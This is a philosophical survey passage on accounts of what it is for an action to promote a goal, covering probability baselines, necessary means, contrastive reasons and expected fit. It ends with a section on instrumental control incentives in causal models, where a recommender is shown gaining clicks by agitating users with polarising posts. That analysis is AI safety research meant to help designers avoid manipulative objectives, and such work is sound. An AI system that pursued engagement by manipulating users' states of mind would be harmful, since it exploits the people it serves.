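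Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, also looks at the probability before the act, but excludes some of what affects it. His baseline is the "antecedent intrinsic likelihood" of the goal. A fair die has an intrinsic probability of one in six of coming up three. This probability would be the same even if God always kept the die rolling until it came up three, because God's help isn't a property of rolling the die. Similarly, Coates thinks Black's readiness to help Julie doesn't affect the intrinsic likelihood that she gets what she wants. That likelihood is less than 1 because she might not press the button, so pressing it promotes her desire. The same goes for Debbie, who might have pressed C, and for Austin, who might have moved.

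This gives all the answers that Behrends and DiPaolo wanted. But in *Reason to Promotion Inferences* (2015), they understandably find the notion of an antecedent intrinsic probability unclear. It is much harder to say which facts are intrinsic to Julie's getting what she wants than to say which properties belong to a die. The relevant facts exclude Black, but they presumably have to include the wiring that makes her button work, or pressing it wouldn't raise the probability of anything. It is also unclear whether Bertie's conscientiousness is intrinsic. If it is, Coates has the same problem as Lin.

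### Doing better than the worst option

Elson thinks the mistake is to let an agent's reasons depend on how likely the agent is to do various things. We could avoid this by treating all the options as equally likely and using their average chance of success as the baseline, but this has an absurd result. Rhys can buy any number of raffle tickets from none to 500, so his average chance of winning is one half. Buying ten tickets gives him only a one in fifty chance, so it wouldn't promote his goal. The average also depends on how we count the options. Whether I have a reason to give you £20 for lottery tickets shouldn't depend on whether the smaller change in my pocket is a single £1 coin or several silver coins. Elson knows of nobody who defends this view.

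His own baseline is much lower. An action A promotes a goal D if and only if the agent is able to do some other action B that would make D less likely, so that p(D | A) > p(D | B). Anything other than the worst available option therefore promotes the goal.

Whether pressing A promotes Debbie's desire then depends on whether she can press C. If C is locked in a glass case, she can't fail, so pressing A promotes nothing. If she can press C, pressing A promotes her desire even if there is no chance that she ever would press C. This seems to be the difference between Debbie and Julie that certainty alone did not explain.

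Here is how the five baselines handle the four cases:

| Baseline | Debbie presses A | Julie presses her button | Austin does nothing | Bertie trains sporadically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not doing the act | No | No | Yes | No |
| Doing nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The moment before the act | Only if she might have pressed C | No | Yes, unless he was certain to do nothing | No |
| Antecedent intrinsic likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
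| The worst available option | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the table, "Yes" means that the action promotes the agent's goal. The table is based on the assumptions that Debbie can press C and would fail by doing nothing, and that for Bertie, doing nothing means not training. Bertie's case is also a problem for Finlay's account, because if Bertie doesn't train sporadically, he will almost certainly train regularly, so his chance of finishing is about .93, far above .2.

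If Julie doesn't promote her desire, the lowest baseline is the only one that gets every case right. The cost is that people have a great many reasons. In Elson's example, someone has $10,000 and wants to have $20,000 in ten years. These are the options and the chances of success:

- invest all the money: .7
- put it in a savings account: .3
- do nothing: .1
- give half of it to charity: .05
- give all of it to charity: .01

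Giving away half the money promotes the goal of doubling it, because giving away all of it would be even worse.

Elson accepts this and tries to make it sound less strange. Someone who gave away half could at least say in mitigation that it wasn't everything. Elson then supposes that the person also very much wants to appear on a list of donors to an old college, and that a gift of any size would be enough. The choice is now between giving half and giving everything, and giving half is clearly better because it leaves some chance of doubling the money. According to Elson, giving half always had this advantage, but it wasn't worth mentioning while there were much better options. Schroeder made the same kind of point about the reason to eat your car.

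The college example shows that the desire for money favours giving half rather than giving everything, and everyone can agree with that. But it doesn't follow that the desire favours giving half, full stop. The example seems to work only because it removes the better options from consideration.

A related worry is that the same goal now gives people reasons both for and against every option in the middle of the list. Justin Snedegar thinks a single fact cannot be both reasons. Elson replies with the example of someone who wants the strongest coffee available. There is very weak coffee in the bathroom, fairly strong coffee in the study and espresso in the kitchen. The fact that there is fairly strong coffee in the study is a reason to go there, given what is in the bathroom, and a reason not to, given what is in the kitchen. This sounds reasonable, but again that is because each claim mentions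 an alternative.

Because the baseline is low, adding a way to fail can also create reasons. Suppose Julie also had a second button that would stop Black and ruin her chances. Pressing the first button would now promote her desire, and so would leaving both buttons alone, though neither option is more likely to succeed than before.

Elson thinks it helps Humeans if reasons are easy to have. If reasons that depend on promotion are easy to have on any theory, the "too many reasons" objection is no longer a special problem for the Humean one. But this reply is only as plausible as the baseline it uses to measure promotion.

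He also notes that we could do without a baseline. If we consider only one goal, we can find the option a person has most reason to choose by ranking her options by their chance of success. But we can't tell from the ranking which options she has any reason to choose at all. Elson thinks we should give up on that question only as a last resort, whereas Sharadin and Dellsén conclude that an action promotes a goal only in contrast with some particular alternative.

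### What kind of probability?

The examples so far have taken their probabilities as given. In *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, Behrends and DiPaolo (2016) argue that a defender of a probability-raising account must also explain what these probabilities are. They call this the Interpretation Question and reject three answers to it.

The probability could be objective chance, the chance that something really has of happening, whatever anyone believes about it. But the world might be deterministic, so that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Some philosophers think that every chance in such a world is either 0 or 1. If they are right and our world is deterministic, no action ever raises the chance of anything, so nobody ever promotes a desire. But people would surely still have reasons to open umbrellas if physicists discovered that the world was deterministic.

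Other philosophers think that a deterministic world can contain chances between 0 and 1. Fischer, who chooses objective probabilities, acknowledges that he must either accept this view or deny that the world is deterministic.

Schroeder's theory is about objective reasons, so it fits poorly with treating the probabilities as the agent's own degrees of belief. Nate doesn't know about his surprise party, so given his beliefs, going home wouldn't make a surprise any more likely. Yet Schroeder needs to say that going home promotes Nate's desire. Using degrees of belief would also change the verdict on Julie. She doesn't know about Black, so given her beliefs, pressing the button makes a big difference.

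The remaining answer is evidential probability, which measures how strongly the evidence supports something. Evidence often gives little indication of how likely an outcome is. In such cases, people commonly use the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely if the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The well-known problem is that the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

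For example, a woman has lost her keys and has no idea where they are. She can search the car, or do nothing and rely on a friend who has a 40 per cent chance of finding them. If we divide the possibilities into the car and the house, searching the car has a one in two chance of success and promotes her goal on Schroeder's baseline. If we divide them into the car, the kitchen and the bedroom, it has a one in three chance and doesn't, even though nothing about the keys or the evidence has changed.

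Behrends and DiPaolo don't claim to rule out every answer. Someone could defend the awkward results, or combine one of the three kinds of probability with different assumptions. Sharadin and Dellsén think we can accept more than one kind. On their view, what in fact promotes a desire depends on objective chances, and what promotes it according to someone depends on that person's subjective probabilities. This fits the distinction between objective and subjective reasons well. The person who mistakes petrol for gin can promote her desire according to her own probabilities without promoting it in fact. But accepting both kinds doesn't solve the problem about determinism, which concerns what promotes a desire in fact.

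Another difficulty with the expression p(D | A) is that an action can be a sign that someone will get what she wants without helping to bring it about. For this reason, Behrends and DiPaolo avoid stating promotion as a mere inequality between probabilities. They require the action to increase the probability, not just go along with a higher one. For example, a comedy post is a sure sign of a click when the recommender's matching policy picks it, but not when an engineer forces it onto the screen.

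Sharadin and Dellsén mention a possible replacement, the probability that an outcome would occur if the agent were to act in a certain way. This would also help Elson with a technical problem. The usual way to calculate p(D | C) is to divide the probability of D and C together by the probability of C. If Debbie is certain not to press C, that means dividing by zero. We can still work out what would happen if someone pushed the button, as long as we know how it is wired, but this takes a causal model as well as probabilities.

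## Promotion as taking a necessary means

The necessity account defines promotion without probabilities or baselines. On this account, an action promotes a goal if and only if the agent can't reach the goal without it. On the sufficiency account, an action promotes a goal if and only if it guarantees that the agent will reach the goal. In Rhys's raffle, buying at least one ticket is necessary for winning the bike, and buying all 500 is sufficient.

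Sinclair takes two objections from Schroeder's book, using a version of the party example in which Bradley is the one who wants to dance. Going to the party doesn't guarantee that he will dance, because the dance floor may be too crowded, but he has a reason to go if there is a significant chance that it won't be too crowded. If he could dance somewhere else, going isn't necessary, but he still has a reason to go.

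Sinclair directs both objections at the necessity account, but the crowded floor objection applies only to the sufficiency account. Something can be necessary for a goal and still be unlikely to achieve it, as buying a ticket is for winning a raffle.

The necessity account has trouble with cases in which an end can be reached in more than one way. It implies that Bradley would have a reason to go to the party if it were his only chance to dance, but would lose that reason if a club opened nearby. Similarly, Debbie, who could get what she wanted by pressing either of two buttons, would have no reason to press either one. The account also counts too many actions as promotion. Stegenga (2012) points out in *Probabilizing the end* that breathing is necessary for getting married, but nobody would call it an effective strategy for doing so.

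A defender could reply that Bradley has a reason to go somewhere with dancing, and that going to the party is just one way to act on it. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ought to take a can of beans, and there are two equally good cans on the shelf. It isn't true that she ought to take the left one, or that she ought to take the right one.

But the reply doesn't work when some ways of reaching a goal are better than others. Rhys has more reason to buy 100 tickets than to buy 50, and neither is necessary. A general reason to buy tickets can't explain the difference, because he could act on it by buying just one.

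### What an agent must do

Necessary means are still central to the literature on practical reasoning. Philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means. For example, if someone has a reason to see an exhibition and must buy a ticket to see it, she has a reason to buy a ticket. Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, collects several principles of this kind. According to Schroeder's principle, if someone has an objective reason to do A and must do B to do A, she has an equally weighty objective reason to do B. Kieran Setiya defines a necessary means to an end as something involved in every means the agent could take to that end, provided there is at least one such means.

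Limiting transmission to necessary means has some advantages. A necessary means can't be superfluous, so the doctor has no reason to give Drug 2. A hungry man's desire to end his hunger gives him no reason to kill himself, because he could eat a sandwich instead.

The limit also stops a reason to do one thing from becoming a reason to do anything at all. Suppose that someone has a reason to post a letter, and that reasons transmit both to whatever is necessary for an end and to whatever is sufficient for it. She can't post the letter without posting it or burning it, so she has a reason to post it or burn it. Burning it is sufficient for that, so she has a reason to burn it. The same argument works for any other act. Setiya's definition also blocks the argument at an earlier step, because "posting it or burning it" isn't a means to posting it.

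The necessity account still implies that there can be reasons to take some terrible means. Suppose a college can change its policy only by a unanimous vote, and one old don will never agree to any change. Killing him may then be necessary to improve the policy. Anyone who denies that this is even a slight reason to kill him must reject the necessity account too.

Necessity matters most for the instrumental requirement, a principle of rationality under which people must, roughly, intend the means they believe are necessary for the ends they intend. Suppose someone intends to go to Alaska and believes she could fly there. She can refuse to fly without being irrational, since she may intend to go by sea. But if she believes flying is the only way to get there, still intends to go and refuses to intend to fly, she violates the requirement.

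The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two refinements. The person must believe that she won't reach the end unless she *intends* the means. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt needn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. The person must also believe that she has to intend the means now. A new doctoral student needn't yet intend to file the paperwork due after her dissertation.

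Other considerations can outweigh a reason, but the instrumental requirement is strict. Anyone who is incoherent in the way just described violates it, whatever her reasons.

This doesn't mean there is always a reason to take the means. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. It would be absurd to conclude that he ought to intend the murder. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* avoids this result by defending a requirement either to intend the means or not to intend the end. The ruler can satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power. The requirement therefore concerns how someone's intentions and beliefs fit together, and it does not support the necessity account of promotion.

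The word "must" also seems to involve necessity. "To get there by noon, you must take the train" implies that there is no other way, whereas "you ought to take the train" allows that there may be other, worse ways. Finlay (2021), in *Oughts and Ends*, interprets the "ought" of prediction in terms of probability and treats the "ought" of means and ends as the same "ought" with "in order that" added. This account seems less promising for "must", since we don't say that someone must take the train just because it is her best chance of arriving by noon.

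Philosophers disagree about how much of a reason transmits even to a necessary means. In a well-known example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. To do so he must accept the commission, but if he accepts it, he will probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position but would almost certainly write the review. Procrastinate seems to have less reason to accept than Dispatch does, and perhaps he ought to decline.

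In *Instrumental Normativity*, Kiesewetter defends the principle that people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do. He argues that the objections to it rest on actualism, roughly the view that what people ought to do now depends on what they would actually do later. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do.

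This seems a good reply about what Procrastinate ought to do, since laziness is a poor excuse. But he could still have less reason to accept than Dispatch does, because Procrastinate's laziness affects what will happen after he has chosen, much as an illness would. Bertie's conscientiousness was irrelevant to his reasons for training because it affected only which option he would choose.

### Any means that might help

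Brunero quotes a more generous principle from Niko Kolodny. If someone has a reason to reach an end, she also has a reason to do anything that has some probability of helping to bring it about, as long as the help isn't superfluous. The strength of this reason depends on that probability and on her reasons for the end. On this principle, Bradley has a reason to go to the party despite the crowds and the other clubs.

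Kolodny adds that the principle can't be applied again to the reasons it produces, as Ryan Millsap's example of Kenny shows. Kenny has a reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette, and so a reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf would be one way to do that, but it would use up all the flour and ruin the display.

Stegenga objects that the idea of "helping to bring about" an end is unclear, and that the account relies mostly on it. A man who drinks a lot of whiskey and gets into a bar fight will probably still live past midnight, but the drinking and fighting are not means to living past midnight. Since the probability of the end given the action is high, only the word "helping" excludes them as means.

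Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, tries to do without that word. He counts an action as a means to an end if it does better than Elson's baseline, the worst available action, and he adds a formula for weight:

weight of the reason = weight of the end × (p(end | action) − p(end | worst available action))

Suppose Bedke has a .75 chance of finishing a paper if he stays at home, .5 if he goes to the park and .25 if he goes to the movies. If finishing the paper has a weight of 100, he has a reason of weight 50 to stay at home, a reason of weight 25 to go to the park and no reason to go to the movies.

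The formula also explains the difference between the two professors. A professor who declines has no chance of writing the review, so the weight of the reason to accept is the weight of the end multiplied by the chance that the professor writes the review after accepting. But an action needn't be necessary for the end's whole weight to transmit to it. Debbie is certain to succeed if she presses A and certain to fail if she presses C, so her reason to press A is as weighty as her end, even though pressing B would work just as well.

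Bedke argues against Kolodny with an example about missile defence. A nuclear warhead is on its way, and an interceptor already in the air has a .5 chance of stopping it. The defender can either fire a second interceptor, which has a .5 chance of hitting the warhead if the first misses, or send an electromagnetic pulse, which has a .4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives, but she can't do both.

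| Action | Chance that the warhead is stopped | Chance that this action stops it | Chance that this action stops it when the first interceptor would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | .5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire a second interceptor | .75 | .25 | .25 |
| Send the pulse | .7 | .4 | .2 |

She clearly has most reason to fire the second interceptor. But the pulse is more likely to be what stops the warhead, so Bedke thinks Kolodny's principle wrongly favours the pulse. His objection overlooks the principle's condition that the help must not be superfluous. When the pulse disables the warhead, half the time the first interceptor would have hit it anyway. If we leave out those cases, as the last column does, the second interceptor comes out ahead by the same amount as on Bedke's formula. Bedke allows that the two accounts might agree if Kolodny means "helping" broadly enough.

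Kolodny's principle and Bedke's account seem to disagree about Debbie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a means is superfluous if the end would still be achieved without it. If Debbie hadn't pressed A, she would have pressed B, so on this definition pressing A was superfluous and Kolodny's principle gives her no reason to do it. Bedke's account works better here because it compares A with C.

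The disadvantage of Bedke's account is that whether an action is a means depends on what else is available. Bedke is "conflicted" about the account for this reason, and his close second choice is to count any action that makes the end probable to some degree as a means. But then going to the movies could be a means to finishing the paper even when it is the worst thing the agent could do.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

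We could also try to repair the necessity account by weakening it. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for the fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. The three conditions were sufficient together, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls a condition like the short circuit an "inus condition". Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, describes it as a "non-redundant" part of the sufficient condition, which is more accurate than "necessary" because something else might have been able to take its place.

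Applied to promotion, the idea is that an action promotes a goal if and only if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the goal. This handles Debbie's two buttons well, because her pressing A and the wiring of that button together suffice for her success, and the wiring alone doesn't. It makes no difference that B would have worked too. The test also excludes Drug 2, because Drug 1 is sufficient with or without it.

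Julie also passes, because pressing her button is sufficient given the wiring, whatever Black is planning. Those who think she promotes nothing could add a condition. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2021) combines a similar test for causes, which Wright developed in the 1980s, with the requirement that the test fail in at least one alternative scenario. If we require the same of promotion, Debbie still passes, because pressing C wouldn't have been part of any set that suffices for her goal. Julie fails, because leaving the button alone would have been part of such a set, together with Black's plan. But this condition compares the action with alternatives, which the necessity account was supposed to avoid.

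Acts that only raise the chance of achieving a goal are harder to accommodate. Suppose Rhys buys 50 tickets and wins with number 37. Buying that ticket and the result of the draw were both part of a sufficient set, but buying the other 49 wasn't. If he had lost, none of his purchases would have promoted his goal. Whether he had a reason to buy a ticket would then depend on a draw that hadn't happened yet.

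We could include conditions that might hold as well as those that do. Buying any ticket would then pass the test, because any number might come up. But buying 50 tickets and buying 100 would both pass, so the test wouldn't explain why he has more reason to buy 100. To explain that, we would have to use probabilities again, by considering how likely the missing conditions are.

There may sometimes be no sufficient set. Mackie applies his term only where some condition, however complicated, is both necessary and sufficient for the result. Suppose Debbie's button works nine times out of ten, and nothing determines whether it will work each time. Then no set that includes pressing it guarantees success, but she obviously has a reason to press it. We could require only that the set make success likely enough, but then we would have to choose a threshold, which would be another baseline.

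It seems best to use necessity to explain what agents are required to do and promotion to explain what they have some reason to do. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that she must intend to fly there is required either to intend to fly or to give up the trip. But whether she has any reason to fly, and how strong that reason is, depends on how much flying would help compared with something else she could do.

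## Promotion as comparison between options and as closeness to the goal

The accounts of promotion so far all give a verdict on a single act, which either promotes the goal or doesn't. Sharadin and Dellsén think this is a mistake. On their contrastive account, an act never promotes a goal outright, only *rather than* some other act. In its simplest form:

doing A rather than B promotes D if and only if p(D | A) > p(D | B)

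There is no baseline here. B is whichever alternative we want to compare with A.

Debbie's case is then no longer a problem. Pressing A or B rather than C promotes her desire, because A and B are certain to work and C is certain to fail. Pressing A rather than B doesn't, because both are certain to work. Training sporadically rather than not at all promotes Bertie's goal of finishing a marathon, because it gives him a .2 chance of finishing instead of .001. Training sporadically rather than regularly doesn't, because regular training would give him a .95 chance. His conscientiousness no longer affects the answer, because the formula doesn't include how likely he is to choose each option.

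### The missing alternative

People often say that buying a lottery ticket promotes someone's goal of winning, without naming an alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such claims as shorthand for comparisons. They appeal to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If a speaker names no alternative, listeners assume that the alternative is not doing the thing. This might explain why Finlay chose "not doing it" as his baseline, and why Schroeder found "doing nothing" natural.

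But the usual assumption gives an awkward result for Debbie. If she didn't press A, she would press B, so pressing A rather than not pressing it promotes nothing. Sharadin and Dellsén accept this, so on their view the plain claim that Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A is true only if the context makes C the relevant alternative. Elson finds this unsatisfying, because it seems clear that she promotes her desire whatever the context. But perhaps this seems clear because readers already have C in mind, since it is the only button that could make her fail.

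Context can supply other alternatives too. Snedegar suggests in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons* that the alternatives are often the options under discussion, and that a speaker can also indicate them by stressing a word. In "You have a reason to buy some milk", stressing "milk" suggests that the alternative is buying juice, while stressing "buy" suggests that it is stealing the milk.

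### Reasons for one thing rather than another

If reasons depend on promotion and promotion is contrastive, reasons are presumably contrastive too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the example of someone whose guests are vegetarian. That is a reason to make vegetable lasagna rather than roast duck, but not a reason to make it rather than mushroom risotto.

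Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, develops this into a theory. He assumes that we can rank acts by how well they promote a given objective, and defines reasons relative to a set of options:

- A fact is a reason *for* an act, out of a set, if it explains why the act promotes some objective better than every other option in the set.
- A fact is a reason *against* an act, out of a set, if it explains why some other option in the set promotes an objective better.

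Snedegar makes the definitions lopsided so that one goal cannot make the same fact a reason both for and against an option in the middle of the ranking.

They also prevent reasons from changing erratically as the options change. Suppose Bill's high blood pressure is a reason to order fish when the options are fish, pork and beef. If the kitchen runs out of pork, his blood pressure must still be a reason to order fish rather than beef. Similarly, if someone's goal of getting fit favours jogging over walking, and walking over driving, it must also favour jogging over driving.

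But the definition of a reason *for* an act is very demanding. When Debbie can press any of the three buttons, she has no reason to press A, because B is just as good. Snedegar softens this by pointing out that she has a reason to press A rather than C, a reason against pressing C, and a reason to press "A or B" if we count that as one option. Elson gives a harder case, in which Rhys can buy all 500 raffle tickets. The definition implies that he has no reason to buy 499, even though they would make him almost certain to win the bike. Elson thinks this confuses what Rhys has some reason to do with what he ought to do, which seems right. We could avoid the problem by comparing options only in pairs, since Rhys clearly has a reason to buy 499 tickets rather than 498.

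Snedegar argues that reasons also depend on how finely we describe the options. Professor Procrastinate is asked to write a review but would probably never write it, so he has a reason to decline rather than accept. But suppose the options are to decline, to accept and write, and to accept and not write. Accepting and writing is the best of these for the profession, so his procrastination is no longer a reason to decline. This leaves open which description he should use when deciding how to reply.

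### What to do

This is an example of a more general worry: someone deciding what to do needs an answer about her whole situation, and learning that one option beats another may not help her much. In *Contrastive Reasons*, a review of Snedegar's book of the same name, Lillehammer (2017) describes someone who will soon be fired. This is a reason for him to leave his savings alone rather than spend them on drink, but much less obviously a reason to leave them alone rather than invest them in learning new skills. If he considers only the first comparison, he may miss the best option.

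The obvious solution is to rank all the options, as Elson does, and choose the best, which for Bertie is regular training. Snedegar similarly suggests that moral reasons may be relative to a special set containing everything the agent could do, with options treated as separate wherever they differ morally.

The ranking doesn't determine whether Bertie has a reason to train sporadically, apart from any comparison with other options. Contrastivists think this question is incomplete unless it specifies an alternative, and Bertie doesn't seem to lose anything if they are right. Lillehammer, who reviews the theory sympathetically, is also unsure what is at stake in calling something a very weak reason rather than no reason at all. More seems to be at stake for Schroeder, who wanted to show that everyone has a reason not to torture. On a contrastive view, he would have to specify the alternatives,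 and showing that everyone has a reason not to torture children rather than do something even worse would fall short of his aim.

### Closeness to the goal

All of this assumes that promoting a goal means making it more likely. In *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, Sharadin (2014) argued that some acts promote a desire without changing the probability that it is satisfied.

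Some of these desires are certain to come true. If Debbie would never press C, she was going to succeed anyway, but her desire was still unsatisfied until she pressed a button. Others are impossible to satisfy. Someone who wants to have no desires can't get what she wants while she still wants it. But if Buddhist training would reduce her desires from 511 to 499, she seems to have a reason to do it. Someone who wants to live forever seems to have a reason to take a pill that adds a thousand years to her life, even if living forever is impossible.

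Sharadin's explanation is that these acts bring the world closer to what the person wants. He calls the match between a desire's content and the world "fit". For someone who wants six bars of chocolate, a world in which she has four fits better than one in which she has three. On the simplest version of this account, an act promotes a desire if and only if the world it brings about fits the desire better than the world did before. This version requires only that we can say which of two worlds fits better, or that they fit equally well.

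This account implies that Debbie promotes her desire, and that Julie does too, even though Black is ready to step in. It also correctly implies that nobody can promote a desire to have at least one desire, since anyone who has that desire has already satisfied it.

However, it fails in simpler cases. In Sharadin's example, he wants to go to the State Fair, but his car has no petrol. Filling the tank obviously promotes his desire, but it doesn't improve the fit between the world and what he wants, because he is still at home. He therefore concluded that an act can promote a desire either by improving the fit or by making full satisfaction more likely.

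### Nearby desires

DiPaolo and Behrends reply that people who want something impossible usually want something possible as well. Agatha wants to have no desires, and she knows that she must get rid of some before she can get rid of them all, so she probably also wants to have fewer. The training would satisfy that second desire, which explains why she has a reason to train. If she doesn't want fewer desires, it is no longer obvious that she has any reason to train. She might even want to have many desires if she has to have any. DiPaolo and Behrends recommend "checking the neighborhood" for other desires that the act would satisfy before concluding that it promotes a particular one.

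Sharadin (2016), in *Checking the Neighborhood*, accepts the advice but thinks it only moves the problem. He changes the example slightly, so that Agatha wants none of her desires ever to be satisfied. This desire can't be satisfied, because then one of her desires would be satisfied. Suppose she also wants fewer of her desires to be satisfied. Presumably she has a reason to want this because she wants none of them to be satisfied. If all reasons depend on promotion, having the second desire must promote the first, and it can't do so by making the first more likely to be satisfied.

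Sharadin acknowledges that this reply depends on two assumptions. One is that Agatha's first desire gives her a reason for the second, and doesn't merely cause it. The other is that even reasons for having a desire depend on promotion. Sharadin has argued elsewhere that not all reasons depend on promotion, but his opponents had granted for the sake of argument that they do. Anyone who doesn't grant this can say that the second desire is simply an appropriate one for Agatha to have, whether or not having it promotes anything. Elson suggests instead that someone with Agatha's strange desire probably thinks satisfying desires is bad, which would explain both of her desires.

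To test the fit account directly, we need an impossible desire with no such neighbour. Elson imagines someone in Montreal who longs to drive across Canada and watch the sun set over the Pacific. The world has run out of fuel, and he has only enough left to reach Saskatchewan. Driving there would be pointless, although it would take him more than halfway. Similarly, someone who longs to visit another star does not have a reason to take the lift to the top floor whenever that would bring her slightly closer to one.

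These examples are convincing if fit is just a physical or numerical resemblance to the goal. Sharadin and Dellsén can avoid them by letting fit depend on what matters to the person. They already allow that two people who each want 100 chocolate bars and have 49 can differ in how well the world fits their desires, if one cares much more about the last 51. Being in Saskatchewan could then fit the desire of Elson's driver no better than being in Montreal.

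But this brings the two sides much closer together. Whether the training promotes Agatha's desire now depends on whether she cares about getting part of the way. DiPaolo and Behrends would describe this concern as a second desire, while Sharadin and Dellsén would call it a feature of the first. It is unclear how we could tell which description is correct.

### Expected fit

The view that either kind of promotion is enough has a more serious problem, which Sharadin noticed. Suppose a woman wants six chocolate bars and has five. Her only way to get a sixth is to trade four of her bars for a bet with a .1 chance of winning five more. The bet promotes her desire because it gives her some chance of having all six, but it will probably leave her with one. If we state the view contrastively, keeping the bars rather than taking the bet also promotes her desire, because it gives a better fit. Each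 option promotes her desire when compared with the other, so the comparison doesn't help her choose.

At first Sharadin was willing to live with this, and treated fit and probability as two separate ways to advance a desire. Sharadin and Dellsén later combined them. They give each possible outcome a number for fit, from 0 if it completely frustrates the desire to 1 if it completely satisfies it. The expected fit of an act is the average fit of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

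expected fit of A = sum over all outcomes of p(outcome | A) × fit of the outcome

Doing A rather than B promotes the desire if and only if A has a higher expected fit than B. They tentatively measure the degree of promotion by the difference in expected fit.

Suppose that each bar is worth one sixth of a perfect fit. Then:

- keeping five bars: 5/6 ≈ .83
- buying the bet: .1 × 1 + .9 × 1/6 = .25

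Keeping the bars rather than buying the bet promotes her desire by about 0.58. Buying the bet would promote it only if the chance of winning were above 0.8.

If a desire can't be partly satisfied, every outcome has a fit of 0 or 1. Expected fit then equals the probability of success, so the verdicts on Debbie and Bertie don't change. But Julie no longer promotes her desire by pressing her button rather than leaving it alone, since she is certain to get what she wants either way.

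The formula has the same form as expected utility, with the fit of one desire in place of utility. If we treat a click as a perfect fit and no click as no fit, the recommender's expected utilities are also expected fits. Matching each user's taste rather than showing everyone comedy promotes clicks by 1 − ½ = ½. Showing everyone the addictive post rather than matching their tastes doesn't promote clicks, because both have an expected fit of 1.

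An engineer can simply write down how much a click is worth, but it is much less clear where the numbers for a person's desire come from. The ordering of worlds that Sharadin started with isn't enough. Suppose the woman needs six bars for a recipe, and fewer are nearly useless to her. Having five might then have a fit of .05, and having one a fit of .01. More bars still fit better than fewer, exactly as before, but the verdict is reversed:

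| Option | Each bar counts equally | Fewer than six are nearly useless |
|---|---|---|
| Keep five bars | .83 | .05 |
| Buy the bet | .25 | .109 |

Sharadin and Dellsén suggest thinking of fit as the proportion of a desire that an outcome satisfies. That works for chocolate, but DiPaolo and Behrends point out that fit is much harder to apply to desires that don't involve quantities. Someone who wants a cup of coffee may not know whether instant coffee fits her desire as well as freshly ground coffee until somebody serves her the instant. Proportions don't even work for one of Sharadin's original examples, the desire to live forever. An extra thousand years is no proportion of eternity, so the pill would leave the fit at zero. We could choose a different scale on which longer lives always score higher, but there are infinitely many of these, and which risks are worth taking for an extra thousand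 years depends on the one we choose.

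## Instrumental control incentives

An agent's utility function scores each outcome, but it doesn't list what the agent will use to raise its score. A recommender whose utility depends only on clicks may also change its users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the instrumental control incentive to identify variables like these opinions. They want to predict a system's behaviour from its objective and environment, so that designers can choose objectives that don't encourage manipulation.

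### Value of control

The definition develops an older idea from decision analysis, called value of control. A variable has positive value of control if an agent could do better by setting the variable itself. To check this for a variable X, we compare the highest expected utility the agent can achieve through its decision with the highest it could achieve if it could also choose a new rule for X. The new rule can use only the inputs that X already has in the graph. X has positive value of control if:

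best expected utility from the decision alone < best expected utility from the decision and a new rule for X

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive" this way. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that this definition includes things the agent can't bring about. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if nothing it did could make the opponent resign. Similarly, a recommender might get more clicks if it could choose the opinions users had before they saw any posts, but it is too late to affect those.

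The example of Bob, who wanted to reach the moon without technology, raised a similar difficulty for Schroeder's theory of reasons. As in Bob's case, the solution is to consider only what the agent can do.

### Changing one effect of a decision

Carey and colleagues therefore asked how much an agent's decision affects its utility by way of X. They called the result a "control incentive", and the 2021 paper added the word "instrumental". According to the 2021 definition, a model with one decision has an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes, if for all optimal policies:

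E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here E[U] is the agent's actual expected utility. E[U(X_d)] is what its expected utility would be if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same in every other respect. This is a nested counterfactual, because it puts one "what if" inside another.

For example, suppose a recommender can show either a neutral post or a polarising one. The neutral post leaves the user calm, and the polarising one leaves the user agitated. The probability of a click depends on both the post and the user's state of mind, and we can make up some numbers for it:

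| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | .5 | .4 |
| Polarising post | .3 | .9 |

Showing the neutral post gives a .5 chance of a click and showing the polarising post gives a .9 chance, so the only optimal policy is to show the polarising post. To test whether there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind, let d be the decision to show the neutral post, which would have left the user calm. If a calm user saw the polarising post, the chance of a click would be .3. This differs from .9, so the incentive exists.

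The recommender could never show a polarising post to a user who stays calm, because in this model polarising posts always agitate people. We consider this case only to separate one effect of the decision from the others. Switching to the neutral post would lower the chance of a click by .4, but that figure combines the loss from calming the user with the gain from showing a calm user a more suitable post. Calming the user while keeping the polarising post would lower the chance by .6.

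This precision depends on quantities that combine incompatible interventions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) notes that critics object to such quantities because estimating them requires assumptions that no experiment could test. Someone who has the full model, as in a simulation, can calculate the quantities directly.

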